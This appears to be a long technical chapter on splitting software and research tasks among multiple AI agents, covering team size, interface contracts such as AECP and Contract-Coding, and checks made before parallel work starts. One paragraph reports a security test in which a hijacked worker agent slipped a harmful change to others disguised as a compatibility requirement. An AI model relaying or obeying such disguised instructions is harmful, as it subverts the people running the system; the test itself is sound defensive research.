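### Features, modules or stages

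People can draw the lines through a project in three familiar ways, and each cuts different dependencies.

| Split by | Example from the contact list | What stays with one agent | What the split cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | "Find a person", from menu to storage | Everything that one request from the user involves | Code that several features share |
| Module | Storage, for every feature | Code that shares data or a design decision | The path of a request through the program |
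| Stage of work | All the design, all the writing or all the testing | One kind of activity | Knowledge gained in one stage that the next one needs |

Marcus is a system that divides coding projects among agents. Its documentation, *Contract-First Task Decomposition*, reports that when Marcus split tightly connected projects by feature, the first agent to start built the data models and other shared code because its own feature needed them. The next agent had little left to do. In several experiments with a dashboard, one agent did 85–95% of the work.

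Marcus now identifies functional areas such as a weather service and a time service, writes down what passes between them, and gives each area to one agent. In a test, two agents did 55.5% and 44.5% of the work on a dashboard with weather and time widgets. The code passed 168 tests but got only a B−, because both agents had concentrated on passing data around and neither had built much of a visible dashboard. The words "display" and "render" in the original request had disappeared between the requirements and the module descriptions. Splitting by feature had avoided this problem, because each task was something the user had asked for.

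This was a single run, and an even split is not a goal in itself, since a project in which one agent naturally does 90% of the work may not need a second agent. But the missing dashboard illustrates a general weakness of splitting by module, because a requirement can involve several modules without belonging to any of them. Marcus's developers plan to give the full list of original requirements to the agent that checks the combined program.

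Splitting by stage works best when each stage produces a small, definite result. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* studies such a case, working out the value-added tax on a sale. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares four ways to divide the work:

- Each step has its own worker.
- One worker handles the rate, exemptions and the reverse charge (under which the buyer pays the tax to the state), while others establish the country and the type of product.
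- One worker establishes the country and type of product, and another does everything after that.
- A single worker does it all.

Each coarser version merges only neighbouring steps, so the dependencies stay in the same order. Two workers need to pass little more than a country and a product category between them.

Investigating a program produces far more than that, which is one reason Kimi Code failed to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. Its orchestrator assigned 17 workers to investigate different behaviours of the original program and none to write code. It waited for all the reports before starting to write the program itself, and it was still planning when the run ended. The result passed 0 of 785 tests. On the same task, Claude Code's orchestrator began writing the program while workers investigated ten areas of behaviour, but it kept starting investigators and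 critics until the deadline, and the program did not build.

Li and colleagues counted 40 instances of this pattern, in which agents investigate in parallel while the work that decides the outcome is delayed. It would have been better to give each worker one behaviour to both investigate and write, much as the seqtk orchestrator divided up that tool's commands.

### The arithmetic of team size

Even a good division leaves some work that one agent must do alone. Suppose a task needs 20 minutes of shared groundwork, 30 minutes of work that divides evenly, and 10 minutes of assembly. With *n* agents it takes 20 + 30/*n* + 10 minutes. If every pair of agents also needs half a minute of coordination, the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs add *n*(*n* − 1)/4 minutes.

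| Workers | Minutes without coordination | Minutes with coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 36 | 41 |
| 10 | 33 | 55.5 |
| 11 | 32.7 | 60.2 |

If coordination takes no time, adding workers always shortens the total, but never to less than 30 minutes. In computing, Amdahl's law describes this limit. Once coordination time is included, a team of four is fastest, and a team of eleven is slower than a single agent.

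In the example, halving the groundwork saves 10 minutes for a team of any size, while going from three workers to ten saves only 7, even if coordination takes no time. Reducing the number of pairs that must coordinate also helps. If workers deal only with the orchestrator, at half a minute per worker, ten of them finish in 38 minutes instead of 55.5.

Very large teams of agents meet the same limit when they combine their work. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) use thousands of agents to translate mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that all changes in such projects pass through a single merge queue, which becomes the bottleneck. Each change to a file forces Lean to recheck everything that depends on that file.

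The best team size depends on how clear the task's structure is at the start. When Geng and Neubig had agents write Python libraries from prepared file structures, four workers did better than two or eight. When the task was to reproduce a research paper, the orchestrator had to work out the structure, and using more than two workers brought almost no improvement.

### Letting the orchestrator choose the team size

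Xue and colleagues tested whether an orchestrator can judge this from the dependency graph. Their AECP system gives a team of coding agents written interface agreements instead of free-form messages. For each of the 104 tasks in the NL2Repo benchmark, the orchestrator (Claude Opus 4.8) grouped connected modules into clusters and assigned one worker to each cluster. Xue and colleagues then compared these teams with a fixed team of three on the same tasks.

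| Workers chosen | Tasks | Average time, chosen team | Average time, team of three | Score, chosen team | Score, team of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 403.2 s | 748.6 s | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 17 | 572.9 s | 629.2 s | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 45 | 849.6 s | 867.2 s | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| More than 3 | 3 | 926.8 s | 931.4 s | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| All | 104 | 639.2 s | 785.7 s | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Letting the orchestrator choose the team size cut the average time by 18.6% without changing the overall score. Almost nine tenths of the saving came from the 39 tasks that it gave to a single worker instead of splitting. These included all 26 tasks that the benchmark classes as easy.

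In the row for three workers, both teams were the same size, so the difference of about 2% in their times gives a rough idea of the random variation. The 46% saving on the one-worker tasks is far larger. The experiment provides little evidence about big teams, because the orchestrator chose more than three workers for only three tasks.

### Working backwards from the deadline

A sound division can still fail if nobody calculates how much time the workers have. The seqtk orchestrator assumed that its 20 workers had two hours, but only 22.5 of the run's 40 minutes were left when it started them. Setting aside 10 minutes for assembly would have left the workers 12.5 minutes.

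One worker never wrote its command, `seq`, so the program did not recognise the command when an official test called it. If the orchestrator had stopped waiting at minute 30, it could have found the gap and used the remaining time to write the command.

### Making an inseparable task separable

Some tasks appear to have only one part. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic ran into one while writing a C compiler. The agents had no orchestrator and no plan for who would do what. Each picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by putting a small text file in a shared folder.

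At first, hundreds of tests failed independently, so each agent could choose a different one to work on. After the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and all of them hit the same error. Each one fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

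Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler the team could trust. His new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler to compile a random selection. If the kernel worked, the selected files had compiled correctly. If it failed, at least one of them had exposed a fault in the agents' compiler, and an agent could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead. For example, halving a set of 64 files each round isolates a single miscompiled file in six rounds. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different errors and could fix them at the same time.

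This method finds faults that show up in one file alone. Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler was used on either one, but failed when it was used on both, perhaps because the code in one relied on something untrue about the other. The agents therefore also had to search for such pairs. The team produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three types of processor, in two weeks and at a cost of just under $20,000.

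The kernel's dependencies were the same before and after the change. GCC let each agent test a few files as if the rest of the work were already complete and correct. Teams that replace or translate an existing program can often do the same by running the old version alongside the new one. A team building something entirely new has no such reference and has to create separate tests some other way.

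### Planning everything first or splitting along the way

Carlini's agents started without a plan, while Yang's and Xue's systems drew up a complete one before any worker began. An advantage of a complete plan is that software can check it with little computation. In AECP, the harness checks file paths, dependencies and the list of functions and classes before it uses the plan. Planning everything in advance suits the benchmarks both groups used, which already come with a detailed specification of what the program should contain.

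The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a plan can change when the work is less predictable. The original run, in August 2026, involved dozens of Claude agents and took 11 days. According to Anthropic, several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, Chen and colleagues' platform, where they used a shared dependency graph of theorems to decide what to prove next.

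Prove2Me stores the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. An agent can therefore prove a large theorem by relying on smaller ones that nobody has proved yet, while other agents work on those. Changing one proof later does not affect the others, as long as the statement it proves stays the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of the sensitivity conjecture, a problem solved in 2019, whose proof they divide into separate results about matrices.

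DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, says the earlier attempts failed because agents had no shared graph and no way to coordinate, so they lost information and repeated work. The platform also made Lean run faster and let agents search for existing results, so the graph alone may not explain the success.

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents both underestimated and overestimated how long parts of the work would take. On day 4, an agent noticed that a lemma (an intermediate result) depended on a theorem the project expected to take months. Another agent had estimated that the lemma would take a few days. On the morning of day 5, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument about Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. On day 7, they rearranged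 the dependency graph so extensively that the count of proved theorems in it temporarily fell. If the division of labour had been fixed on day 1, agents would have been waiting for the wrong results.

This flexibility was safer than it would be in most software projects, where a badly chosen module can end up in the finished product. In Prove2Me's collaborative projects, people check the main theorem, its definitions and the important milestones before work begins, and agents can add any other statements they find useful. A badly chosen intermediate theorem wastes effort but cannot make the final result wrong, because Lean accepts only a complete proof of the original statement.

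Geng and Neubig use a compromise that suits software better. Their orchestrator draws the dependency graph first, then updates it each time a worker's changes are merged and decides what that worker should do next. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system scored 59.1% on the Python libraries, compared with 53.1% for a lone agent, but it took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. The comparison covers the whole system, including its separate workspaces and tests, so it does not show how much the updates to the plan contributed.

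Planning first is most justified for decisions that are hard to change once several workers rely on them, such as how a record in the contact list is defined. Assigning the printing code can wait until a worker is free.

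## What has to be agreed at the boundary between two agents' work?

When Kimi Code had to rebuild python-fsutil, a Python library for handling files, its orchestrator assigned the library's modules to some workers and its tests to others. None of them had a complete description of the functions they shared. According to Li and colleagues, the worker handling file permissions wrote a function that returned a whole number, while the worker writing the tests expected text such as "755", a common code for who may read, change and run a file. Other tests used different inputs from those the functions took. The first combined test run produced nine failures, and the orchestrator had to reconcile the modules with the tests.

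The workers lacked the kind of contract Meyer proposed, a written interface that both sides rely on and somebody can check. A contract between agents also needs to cover deadlines, permissions and other workers' files, because a worker has no information about these unless they are in its instructions.

### The clauses of a contract

The right-hand column of this table is a contract for the contact-list program, in which worker 1 writes the storage and worker 2 writes the search. The program now also records the length of the last call to each person.

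| Clause | What it settles | Contract between storage and search |
|---|---|---|
| Names and call forms | What each side provides and how the other uses it | Storage provides `contacts`; search provides `find(name)` |
| Data representation | The form of whatever crosses the boundary | `contacts` is a list of records; a record is a dictionary with the keys `name`, `phone` and `last_call`; names and phone numbers are text |
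| Units | What a number measures | `last_call` is in seconds |
| Error behaviour | What happens when something goes wrong | If nobody matches, `find` returns an empty list |
| Precondition | What must be true before a call | Storage has loaded the contacts from disk |
| Postcondition | What must be true after it | `find` has returned every record with exactly that name |
| Invariant | What must stay true throughout | Every record has a name; search never changes `contacts` |
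| Files | Who may change what | Worker 1 edits `storage.py`; worker 2 edits `search.py` |
| Permissions | Which actions a worker may take | Neither worker installs packages or uses the network |
| Limits | How much time and money a part may use | 20 minutes and 200,000 tokens each |
| Evidence of completion | What a worker must show | The output of a test that stores two people called Kim and finds both |

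Suppose worker 1 keeps the records in a list, while worker 2, which has no contract, writes code for a dictionary that pairs each name with a record. When that code looks up `contacts["Kim"]`, Python stops with an error because a list accepts only a position, such as `contacts[0]`. The data-representation clause prevents this failure because it lets worker 2 write code from the start that goes through the list and compares names. Agreeing only on names and call forms would not have prevented it, because `contacts` and `find(name)` look the same whether the records are in a list or a dictionary.

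This clause also means worker 1 can no longer switch the storage to a dictionary without breaking the search. Worker 1 could keep the storage format private, as Parnas advised, by providing a function that always returns a list of records.

### Briefs for research and other work

Workers that gather information rarely call each other's functions. Their contract is mostly with the orchestrator, and it settles who looks for what and how they report it. For the semiconductor question from Anthropic's research system, where vague instructions led two workers to investigate the same supply chains, one worker's brief could be:

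- Objective: find out which car makers cut production in 2021 for lack of chips, and by how much.
- Output: one row per car maker, with the number of vehicles lost in the calendar year and a source for each figure.
- Tools and sources: search company filings first, then trade statistics, then news.
- Limits: leave the supply chains of 2025 to the other worker, and stop after 15 searches.

Each item addresses a problem that Anthropic encountered. Its early agents chose pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources, until the developers added rules about source quality. An agent also cannot succeed by searching the public web for information that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Agents judge poorly how much effort a question needs, so Anthropic's instructions include figures. A simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls,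 a direct comparison might need two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten workers with clearly separate responsibilities.

UT Austin's slides apply the same four items to a website that shows an outdated schedule. The worker must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may search and read two folders but not edit anything, and it stops after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. With the file and line, the orchestrator can check the evidence without repeating the search.

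A brief can still omit something the user asked for. Li and colleagues counted 23 coordination failures of this kind. In one, the user wanted the rebuilt Python package icecream to provide its version and author details when a program imported everything from it. The orchestrator left this requirement out of the brief, and the worker returned the relevant file unchanged. The package passed every official test, so the omission would have been easy to miss.

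### How much detail do two agents need?

A contract with eleven clauses takes time to write, and the workers have to read it. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much difference the detail makes, using 51 Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark. A class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Each class came with tests, and the result was the average share of those tests that the finished class passed.

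Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alternate methods of each class and could not communicate. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, and neither could see the constructor, the routine that sets up a new object's data. A program then joined their methods into one class. For comparison, a single agent that could see the constructor wrote the whole class, with no instructions about how to store data.

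| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions that name the data structures, with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same without the worked examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

In one class, for example, the full description includes "add to the job_listings list", while the simplified one has only "Publish positions". The longer wording shows both agents that the jobs are in a list, whichever structure each would otherwise have chosen.

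Detail helped the pair, but it helped the lone agent almost as much. Removing it lowered the pair's score by 33.6 percentage points and the lone agent's by 32.8. The coordination gap, the difference in success between one agent with the whole task and several agents with its parts, stayed between 29.5 and 34.8 points and showed no significant trend. The pair lost more in relative terms, keeping 42% of its original score while the lone agent kept 63%. Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment three times with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and found gaps of 25.5 to 38.8 points.

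Part of this gap exists because only the lone agent could see the constructor. To measure that part, Chacón Sartori ran 50 of the tasks with the constructor visible to everyone and again with it hidden from everyone. These are the averages over all four levels of detail:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

The score falls by 31.1 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Dividing the class accounts for 15.7 of those points, which Chacón Sartori calls the coordination cost. Hiding the constructor accounts for another 11.2, the effect of missing information. The remaining points, about four, appear only when both are done together. For a team that has already divided its work, the easiest improvement in this table is to show both agents the constructor, which raised their score from 41.2%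 to 56.6%.

### Repairing parts that do not fit

In a further experiment on 53 classes, a third agent had to combine the conflicting code that the two agents had written from the least detailed description. It received either that same description or the full one, with or without a list of the conflicts between the two drafts.

| What the merging agent received with the two drafts | Tests passed |
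|---|---|
| Minimal description | 52.7% |
| Minimal description and list of conflicts | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description and list of conflicts | 82.3% |

Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to repair the damage and that conflict reports add nothing. The second conclusion is plausible, because knowing that one draft uses a list and the other a dictionary does not tell an agent which one would pass the tests.

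The list of conflicts came from a program that compares the drafts' code without using a language model. In the main experiment, at the lowest level of detail, it flagged 30 classes, and 29 of them later failed more than half their tests, a precision of 96.7%. But 43 of the 51 classes failed at that level, so random flags would have been right 84% of the time. The program also missed 14 failures. It gives a useful warning and costs almost nothing to run, but its precision makes it look better than it is.

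### Planted habits and a missing comparison

The merging agent may not have repaired anything, because the full description gave it enough to write the class alone. A single agent that worked from the full description without any drafts passed 88.3% of the tests, which suggests that one agent could have achieved what the three did. Chacón Sartori did not test whether the drafts helped, which would require giving the same merging agent the full description without them.

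The agents in this experiment may not have received the names and inputs at all, in which case their drafts would have failed whatever data structures they used. When simply joined, the drafts passed 0.0% of the tests, whereas the main experiment's pairs passed 24.6% with the same level of detail. In the example that Chacón Sartori prints, a class for student records, both agents called the class `Unknown`, and one wrote an `add_student` method that takes a student number and a name, although the description had a name, a grade and a major.

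How much of the gap comes from coordination is also uncertain, because the experiment instructed every pair of agents to prefer opposite data structures and included no pair without those instructions. Chacón Sartori argues that these preferences cannot explain the whole gap, since 15.7 points remained when both agents could see the constructor and were told to keep it. But those agents still had their opposing instructions. If the constructor sets up a dictionary, an agent told both to keep it and to store collections in lists has contradictory instructions, so the 15.7 points may reflect that contradiction as much as the division of work.

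Two other choices made the pair's job harder. The paired agents ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output more varied than the lone agent's setting of 0. The work was also split by alternate methods of one class, which is close to the worst place to divide a program because those methods all use the same private data. An orchestrator that followed Parnas would give the whole class to one worker.

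The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents with different habits produce incompatible code if nobody names the data structures, and that naming them helps. It does not show that a sensibly divided team always loses 25 to 39 points.

### Contracts that the harness enforces

A worker can also read a contract and then write code that does not match it. To measure how much work agents waste in this way and others, Xue and colleagues ran a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that coordinated by free-form messages on the 104 NL2Repo tasks, and had another model, Opus 5, label every step the team took. The team used 26.8% of its tokens finding out things that another member already knew, and 22.2% rewriting code because of incompatible decisions. Xue and colleagues checked 50 of the flagged events by hand and agreed with the model on all of them, though this does not measure how many events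 it missed.

They designed AECP, the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, to prevent this waste. Its workers share one set of files and record what they find out and what they promise in structured entries, and the harness acts on these. If one worker records that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, for instance, the harness shows this note to any other worker that opens the same code. For contracts, the procedure has five steps:

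1. The worker responsible for a module declares its functions and classes, including their inputs, how to call them and what they return.
2. The harness creates a stub, a placeholder with the agreed interface and no working content. The stub has the same file path as the future module, so other workers can write code that imports it straight away. Calling an unfinished function causes an error.
3. Those workers register which functions and classes they rely on.
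4. When the first worker submits its module, the harness compares the code with the latest contract and rejects it if there is a definite mismatch.
5. If the contract changes, the harness notifies every worker that registered for the changed part. They cannot finish until they have read the new version and registered again.

The comparison in step 4 is quick because the harness reads the code without running it. It checks for missing functions, different inputs, contradictory return types and leftover stubs. If a contract specifies a class with an attribute called `errors` and the code creates only `_problems`, the harness rejects the module, and the worker must change either the code or the contract. In runs with Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, the harness rejected 16% of submissions for such mismatches, and 54% of tasks had at least one such rejection.

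When the checker can't resolve a question from the code, it leaves it to the workers' tests. If the contract had promised text for file permissions, the checker would have caught the python-fsutil mismatch in a function that declared a numeric return type or returned a fixed number. It would probably have missed the mismatch if the number came from another function. It also can't tell seconds from minutes, because both are numbers, so a contract needs a units clause and a test even when software enforces the rest.

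### AECP against messages, central merging and one agent

Xue and colleagues compared AECP with three alternatives on three benchmarks in which agents build a Python project from a description. In the first, workers send each other free messages. In the second, modelled on Geng and Neubig's system, workers have separate copies of the files, and a manager tests their changes and merges them one at a time. The third is a single agent. All teams had three workers and the same division of the task. Five models were tested on each benchmark, giving 15 combinations with three runs each. Scores are the average share of tests passed.

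| | All 15 combinations | Doc2Repo, Sonnet 5 | Doc2Repo, Opus 4.8 | NL2Repo, Opus 4.8 | Time on NL2Repo, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.471 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 868 s |
| Free messages | about 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1,194 s |
| Central merging | about 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1,753 s |
| AECP | 0.521 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 775 s |

AECP's average score was 28.2% higher than the free-message team's, 8.5% higher than the central-merging team's and 10.6% higher than a single agent's. It was also faster than the other two teams, by 16.5% and 24.9%. The free-message team scored worse than a single agent on average, so letting workers message each other freely does not guarantee that their parts will fit together.

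AECP's advantage over a single agent depends on the model and the task. With Opus 4.8, the strongest model by these scores, a single agent did slightly better than AECP on Doc2Repo and slightly worse on NL2Repo, but neither difference was larger than the usual variation between runs. When Xue and colleagues sorted the NL2Repo tasks by difficulty in a run with Opus 4.6, the single agent scored best on the easy tasks and used the least time and the fewest tokens. It was slightly ahead on the medium tasks, and AECP led only on the hard ones. Averaged over all 15 combinations, AECP used 46% more tokens than a single agent.

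It is harder to determine how much the contracts themselves contributed. Xue and colleagues started from central merging and added AECP's parts in two steps, using Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo. Sharing the files and the recorded findings reduced token use from 12.31 to 9.17 million per task, and adding contracts reduced it to 7.96 million. Contracts therefore appear to save some rework, but they report no scores for these steps, so the higher scores could come mainly from the shared findings.

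Restricting what workers can exchange also stopped harmful instructions from spreading between them in a security test. Xue and colleagues took over one worker in each of 20 cases and had it pass on a harmful change as if it were a compatibility requirement. With free messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 cases, and a worker carried it out in eight. Under AECP, it reached no other worker because workers had no message channel. The test did not include harmful instructions placed in a contract or in the shared code.

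### When the contract itself is wrong

AECP checks whether code matches its contract, which is little help if the contract leaves out something the program needs. *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026) describes such a case in a game where planes shoot at each other. The agent that wrote the collision detection assumed that the player's plane had a width and a height. The agent that wrote the plane followed the contract, which listed only a position and a health score. A reviewing agent noticed the mismatch and recognised that the contract was at fault, so it added the two dimensions to the contract and told the second agent to add them to the code.

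In Contract-Coding, one shared document describes the whole program. An agent drafts it from a short request such as "build a flying battle game", and another agent checks the draft once for gaps. The document contains the requirements, the folder structure, shared constants, and an entry for each file with its owner, version, status, attributes and methods. Workers receive this document instead of each other's code. For the largest game, the document was about 1,900 tokens, compared with 8,857 for the program. If a worker changes a method's inputs without permission, the system makes the worker undo the change or formally propose an amendment.

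Lin and colleagues tested the system on five games, with ten runs each. Without the contract, the success score fell from 100% to 65% on the plane game and to 85% on Gomoku, a board game. Agents without the contract also left out 18% of the required parts, so some of the benefit came from having a complete list of tasks rather than from agreement on interfaces.

The results were weaker on the hardest game, a dungeon explorer with at least 15 files. Contract-Coding scored 47%, while Google's Gemini Studio scored 63% and took less than a third of the time. The 47% is an average of three measures. The program started without crashing in 90% of cases, but scored only 20% for responding properly to the player and 30% for following the rules of the game. The contracts seem to have made the files fit together without ensuring that the game worked. The comparison is uneven because Contract-Coding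 ran on the much older GPT-4o and Gemini Studio on Gemini 3 Flash.

Contracts can also contradict each other. In Marcus's dashboard experiment, the contract for the Python code and the one for the TypeScript code gave different definitions of `WidgetPosition`, the data that places a widget on the screen. Two workers could each have followed their own contract and still produced parts that did not fit together.

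### Fixing an interface early or leaving it open

Deciding on the interface early lets workers start at the same time, but whoever makes the decision knows the least about the task. Revisions are common even with a detailed plan. In Xue and colleagues' runs with Opus 4.6, 62% of the NL2Repo tasks had at least one interface change that affected another worker.

In the contact list, the orchestrator has to define a record before any worker starts, but it can leave the details of `find` to the worker that writes it, because only the menu uses `find`.

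AECP's planning instructions follow a similar principle. The orchestrator must list every type of data that passes between modules, but if it is unsure of a type's form, it keeps the connection in the plan and leaves the form out. For most functions it records only the name and kind, and doesn't guess the inputs. The worker that writes the module declares the rest once it begins to understand the problem. This is probably safer than a complete contract full of guesses, which other workers would treat as settled.

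Once work has started, any change to the agreement has to reach the workers it affects before they finish. Contract-Coding combines changes to the contract only after all the agents in a round are done, so a worker may complete its part using the old version. Its reviewers can send the part back, but that takes another round. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a system that updates interface descriptions while the agents are writing code. Its experiments support the value of these updates, but assess the structure of the code more than whether it works.

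Two workers may also want to change the same contract at once. If one adds a width to the plane and the other adds a colour, Lin and colleagues keep both additions and let a later check remove anything redundant. They reason that deleting an unnecessary line is easier than reconstructing a missing one, but they expect contracts to become bloated in very large teams.

AECP's required rereading ensures that workers learn of a change, but it does not make them update their code. The checker compares each module with its own contract and does not examine how other modules call it. A worker could read that `find` now needs two inputs, register again and submit code that still gives it one. Only a test that runs both parts together would expose that mistake.

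## What should be checked before parallel work begins?

A test that runs the storage and the search together has to wait until both exist, but an orchestrator can find many mismatches earlier, while the program is still a plan and a set of stubs. Correcting a mismatch at that stage means editing a few lines. Once work has started, every worker that relied on the mistake may have to redo its part.

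This table lists seven checks in a workable order, with failures from the contact-list program.

| Check | Failure it prevents | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement has an owner | Nobody writes the spreadsheet import | A program finds requirements without an owner; a model or a person looks for ones missing from the list |
| The contracts agree, and code can satisfy them | Storage allows two people called Kim, but search must return exactly one | A program compares definitions; a model looks for contradictions; a person decides what the user wants |
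| The stubs fit together | The menu calls `lookup`, but search provides `find` | A program builds the empty project |
| Acceptance tests tell good work from bad | An unwritten search function passes | A model writes the tests; a program runs them; a person confirms the expected answers |
| Workspaces are separate | One worker overwrites the other's file | The harness |
| Time limits fit inside the whole task's limit | Both parts arrive after the deadline | The harness |
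| Somebody takes over failed work | Storage never arrives and everybody waits | The harness requires a name; the orchestrator chooses it |

The evidence for most of these checks comes from individual failures like those in the earlier sections, not from experiments that add or remove one check at a time.

### Owners and contracts

If the orchestrator numbers the requirements and labels each part of the task with the numbers it covers, a program can report any requirement not assigned to a part. This check would have exposed the missing core module in the verifiers package, provided the module was on the list. It cannot find a requirement that the orchestrator never wrote down, but a second agent can list the requirements from the user's request, without seeing the plan, and compare its list with the orchestrator's.

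A program can also detect two definitions of the same name, such as Marcus's two versions of `WidgetPosition`. Contradictions in meaning are harder to find. Suppose the storage contract allows two people to share a name, while the search contract requires a search to return every match and also exactly one record. No code can satisfy both contracts. An agent can find this contradiction by working through an example, such as saving two people called Kim and then searching for Kim, and writing down what each contract requires. If the user's request does not settle which clause should change, a person has to decide.

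A consistent contract can still mean something its author did not intend. Chen and colleagues describe a check for this called read-back, which is used on Prove2Me, the platform for computer-checked proofs. An independent agent sees a formal statement and its definitions, but not the text they came from, and translates them into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translation with the original. In one case, the agent pointed out that a statement also covered the number zero, and that two sets in it did not have to be related. An orchestrator could ask a fresh agent to explain, from the contracts alone, what happens when somebody searches for Kim.

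### The empty project and its tests

Building the project from stubs shows whether the names match. Python stops with an error if the menu imports `lookup` from a file that defines only `find`. A type checker, which compares declared inputs and results without running the code, also reports an error if the menu expects one record but `find` declares a list. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to translating mathematical texts into Lean. Its system orders the statements by dependency and repairs these skeletons until the whole project compiles.

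The orchestrator can then run the acceptance tests on the empty project, where they should fail. If the stub for `find` returns an empty list, a test that searches for an unknown name passes before any agent has implemented `find`. That test is worth keeping, but the part also needs one that fails until `find` works, such as one that stores two people called Kim and checks that `find` returns both.

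Tests can be too strict as well. A test that requires the two Kims in a particular order would reject a correct search if the contract doesn't specify one. Running the tests on a known good answer exposes this problem. A team rebuilding an existing program can use the original program's output as the known good answer. For a new program, the orchestrator can work out a few small cases by hand or write a slow, simple version of one function. A research report usually has no such answer, so a person can only read the criteria and judge whether a good report would meet them.

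### Workspaces, deadlines and replacements

Coding agents often work in separate Git worktrees, which are folders with their own copy of the files but a shared version history. The harness can test this by writing a file in one folder and confirming that it does not appear in another. Agents in separate folders may still share a database or a machine's memory, so the harness should also estimate total demand by multiplying one agent's needs by the number of agents. Martin reports that more than half of Anthropic's runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

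To enforce the deadline, the harness can reject any plan whose starting time, worker time limit and assembly time add up to more than the time allowed for the whole task. This rule would have blocked the seqtk orchestrator's plan, which allowed its workers two hours in a 40-minute run.

Naming a replacement is useful only if the plan also includes a condition for the handover, such as a missed deadline or a third failed test. In their textbook project, Rammal and colleagues assign an agent to each failed task. The agent studies the attempt and writes a guide that the next worker must read before trying again, and it can also recommend splitting the task. They chose fresh agents for this because the orchestrator's answers got worse over dozens of planning rounds, as its context grew.

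### Writing the checks together with the plan

An orchestrator is well placed to define what counts as a good result for a subtask it writes, because it has the context for why the result is needed. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system built around this idea. Its planner gives each subtask named inputs and outputs and a set of checks. Some checks are short Python programs that test, for example, a number or a data format, and others are plain-language instructions for a model that judges the result.

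A worker then does the subtask without seeing the overall task. The result must pass every check. If it fails, the worker tries again with the error message or the judge's explanation, for up to three attempts. If the last attempt fails, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, and the work starts again from the beginning. The planner never sees the benchmark's own tests.

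One competition problem shows what a good check can do. It asks for a value of *x* that never solves this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so the worker answered with both. But at *x* = −2 the left side of the original equation is zero for every *a*, so −2 is always a solution. At *x* = 2 the left side is 16, so only 2 is correct. A general reviewing agent accepted the wrong answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that puts each candidate back into the original equation, which caught the mistake. The worker corrected it on the next attempt.

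Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a lone agent and with a second team whose reviewer judged work only by the subtask's instructions. GPT-4.1 was the lone agent and planned for both teams, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini did the teams' subtasks.

| Benchmark | Lone agent | Team with general reviewer | VeriMAP without replanning | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
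| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Harder programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 31.1% | 40.5% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics (Olympiads) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP beat the other team by about 12 points on the two hardest benchmarks. The checks may not explain the whole gap, because VeriMAP also passed structured, named results between subtasks, while the other team passed raw text. Its lead over the lone agent was only three tasks out of 74 (4 points) on BigCodeBench-Hard and two out of 500 on the Olympiads. Still, VeriMAP's worker model, GPT-4o mini, solved only 25.0% of the Olympiad problems when working alone, so the stronger planner and its checks helped it considerably.

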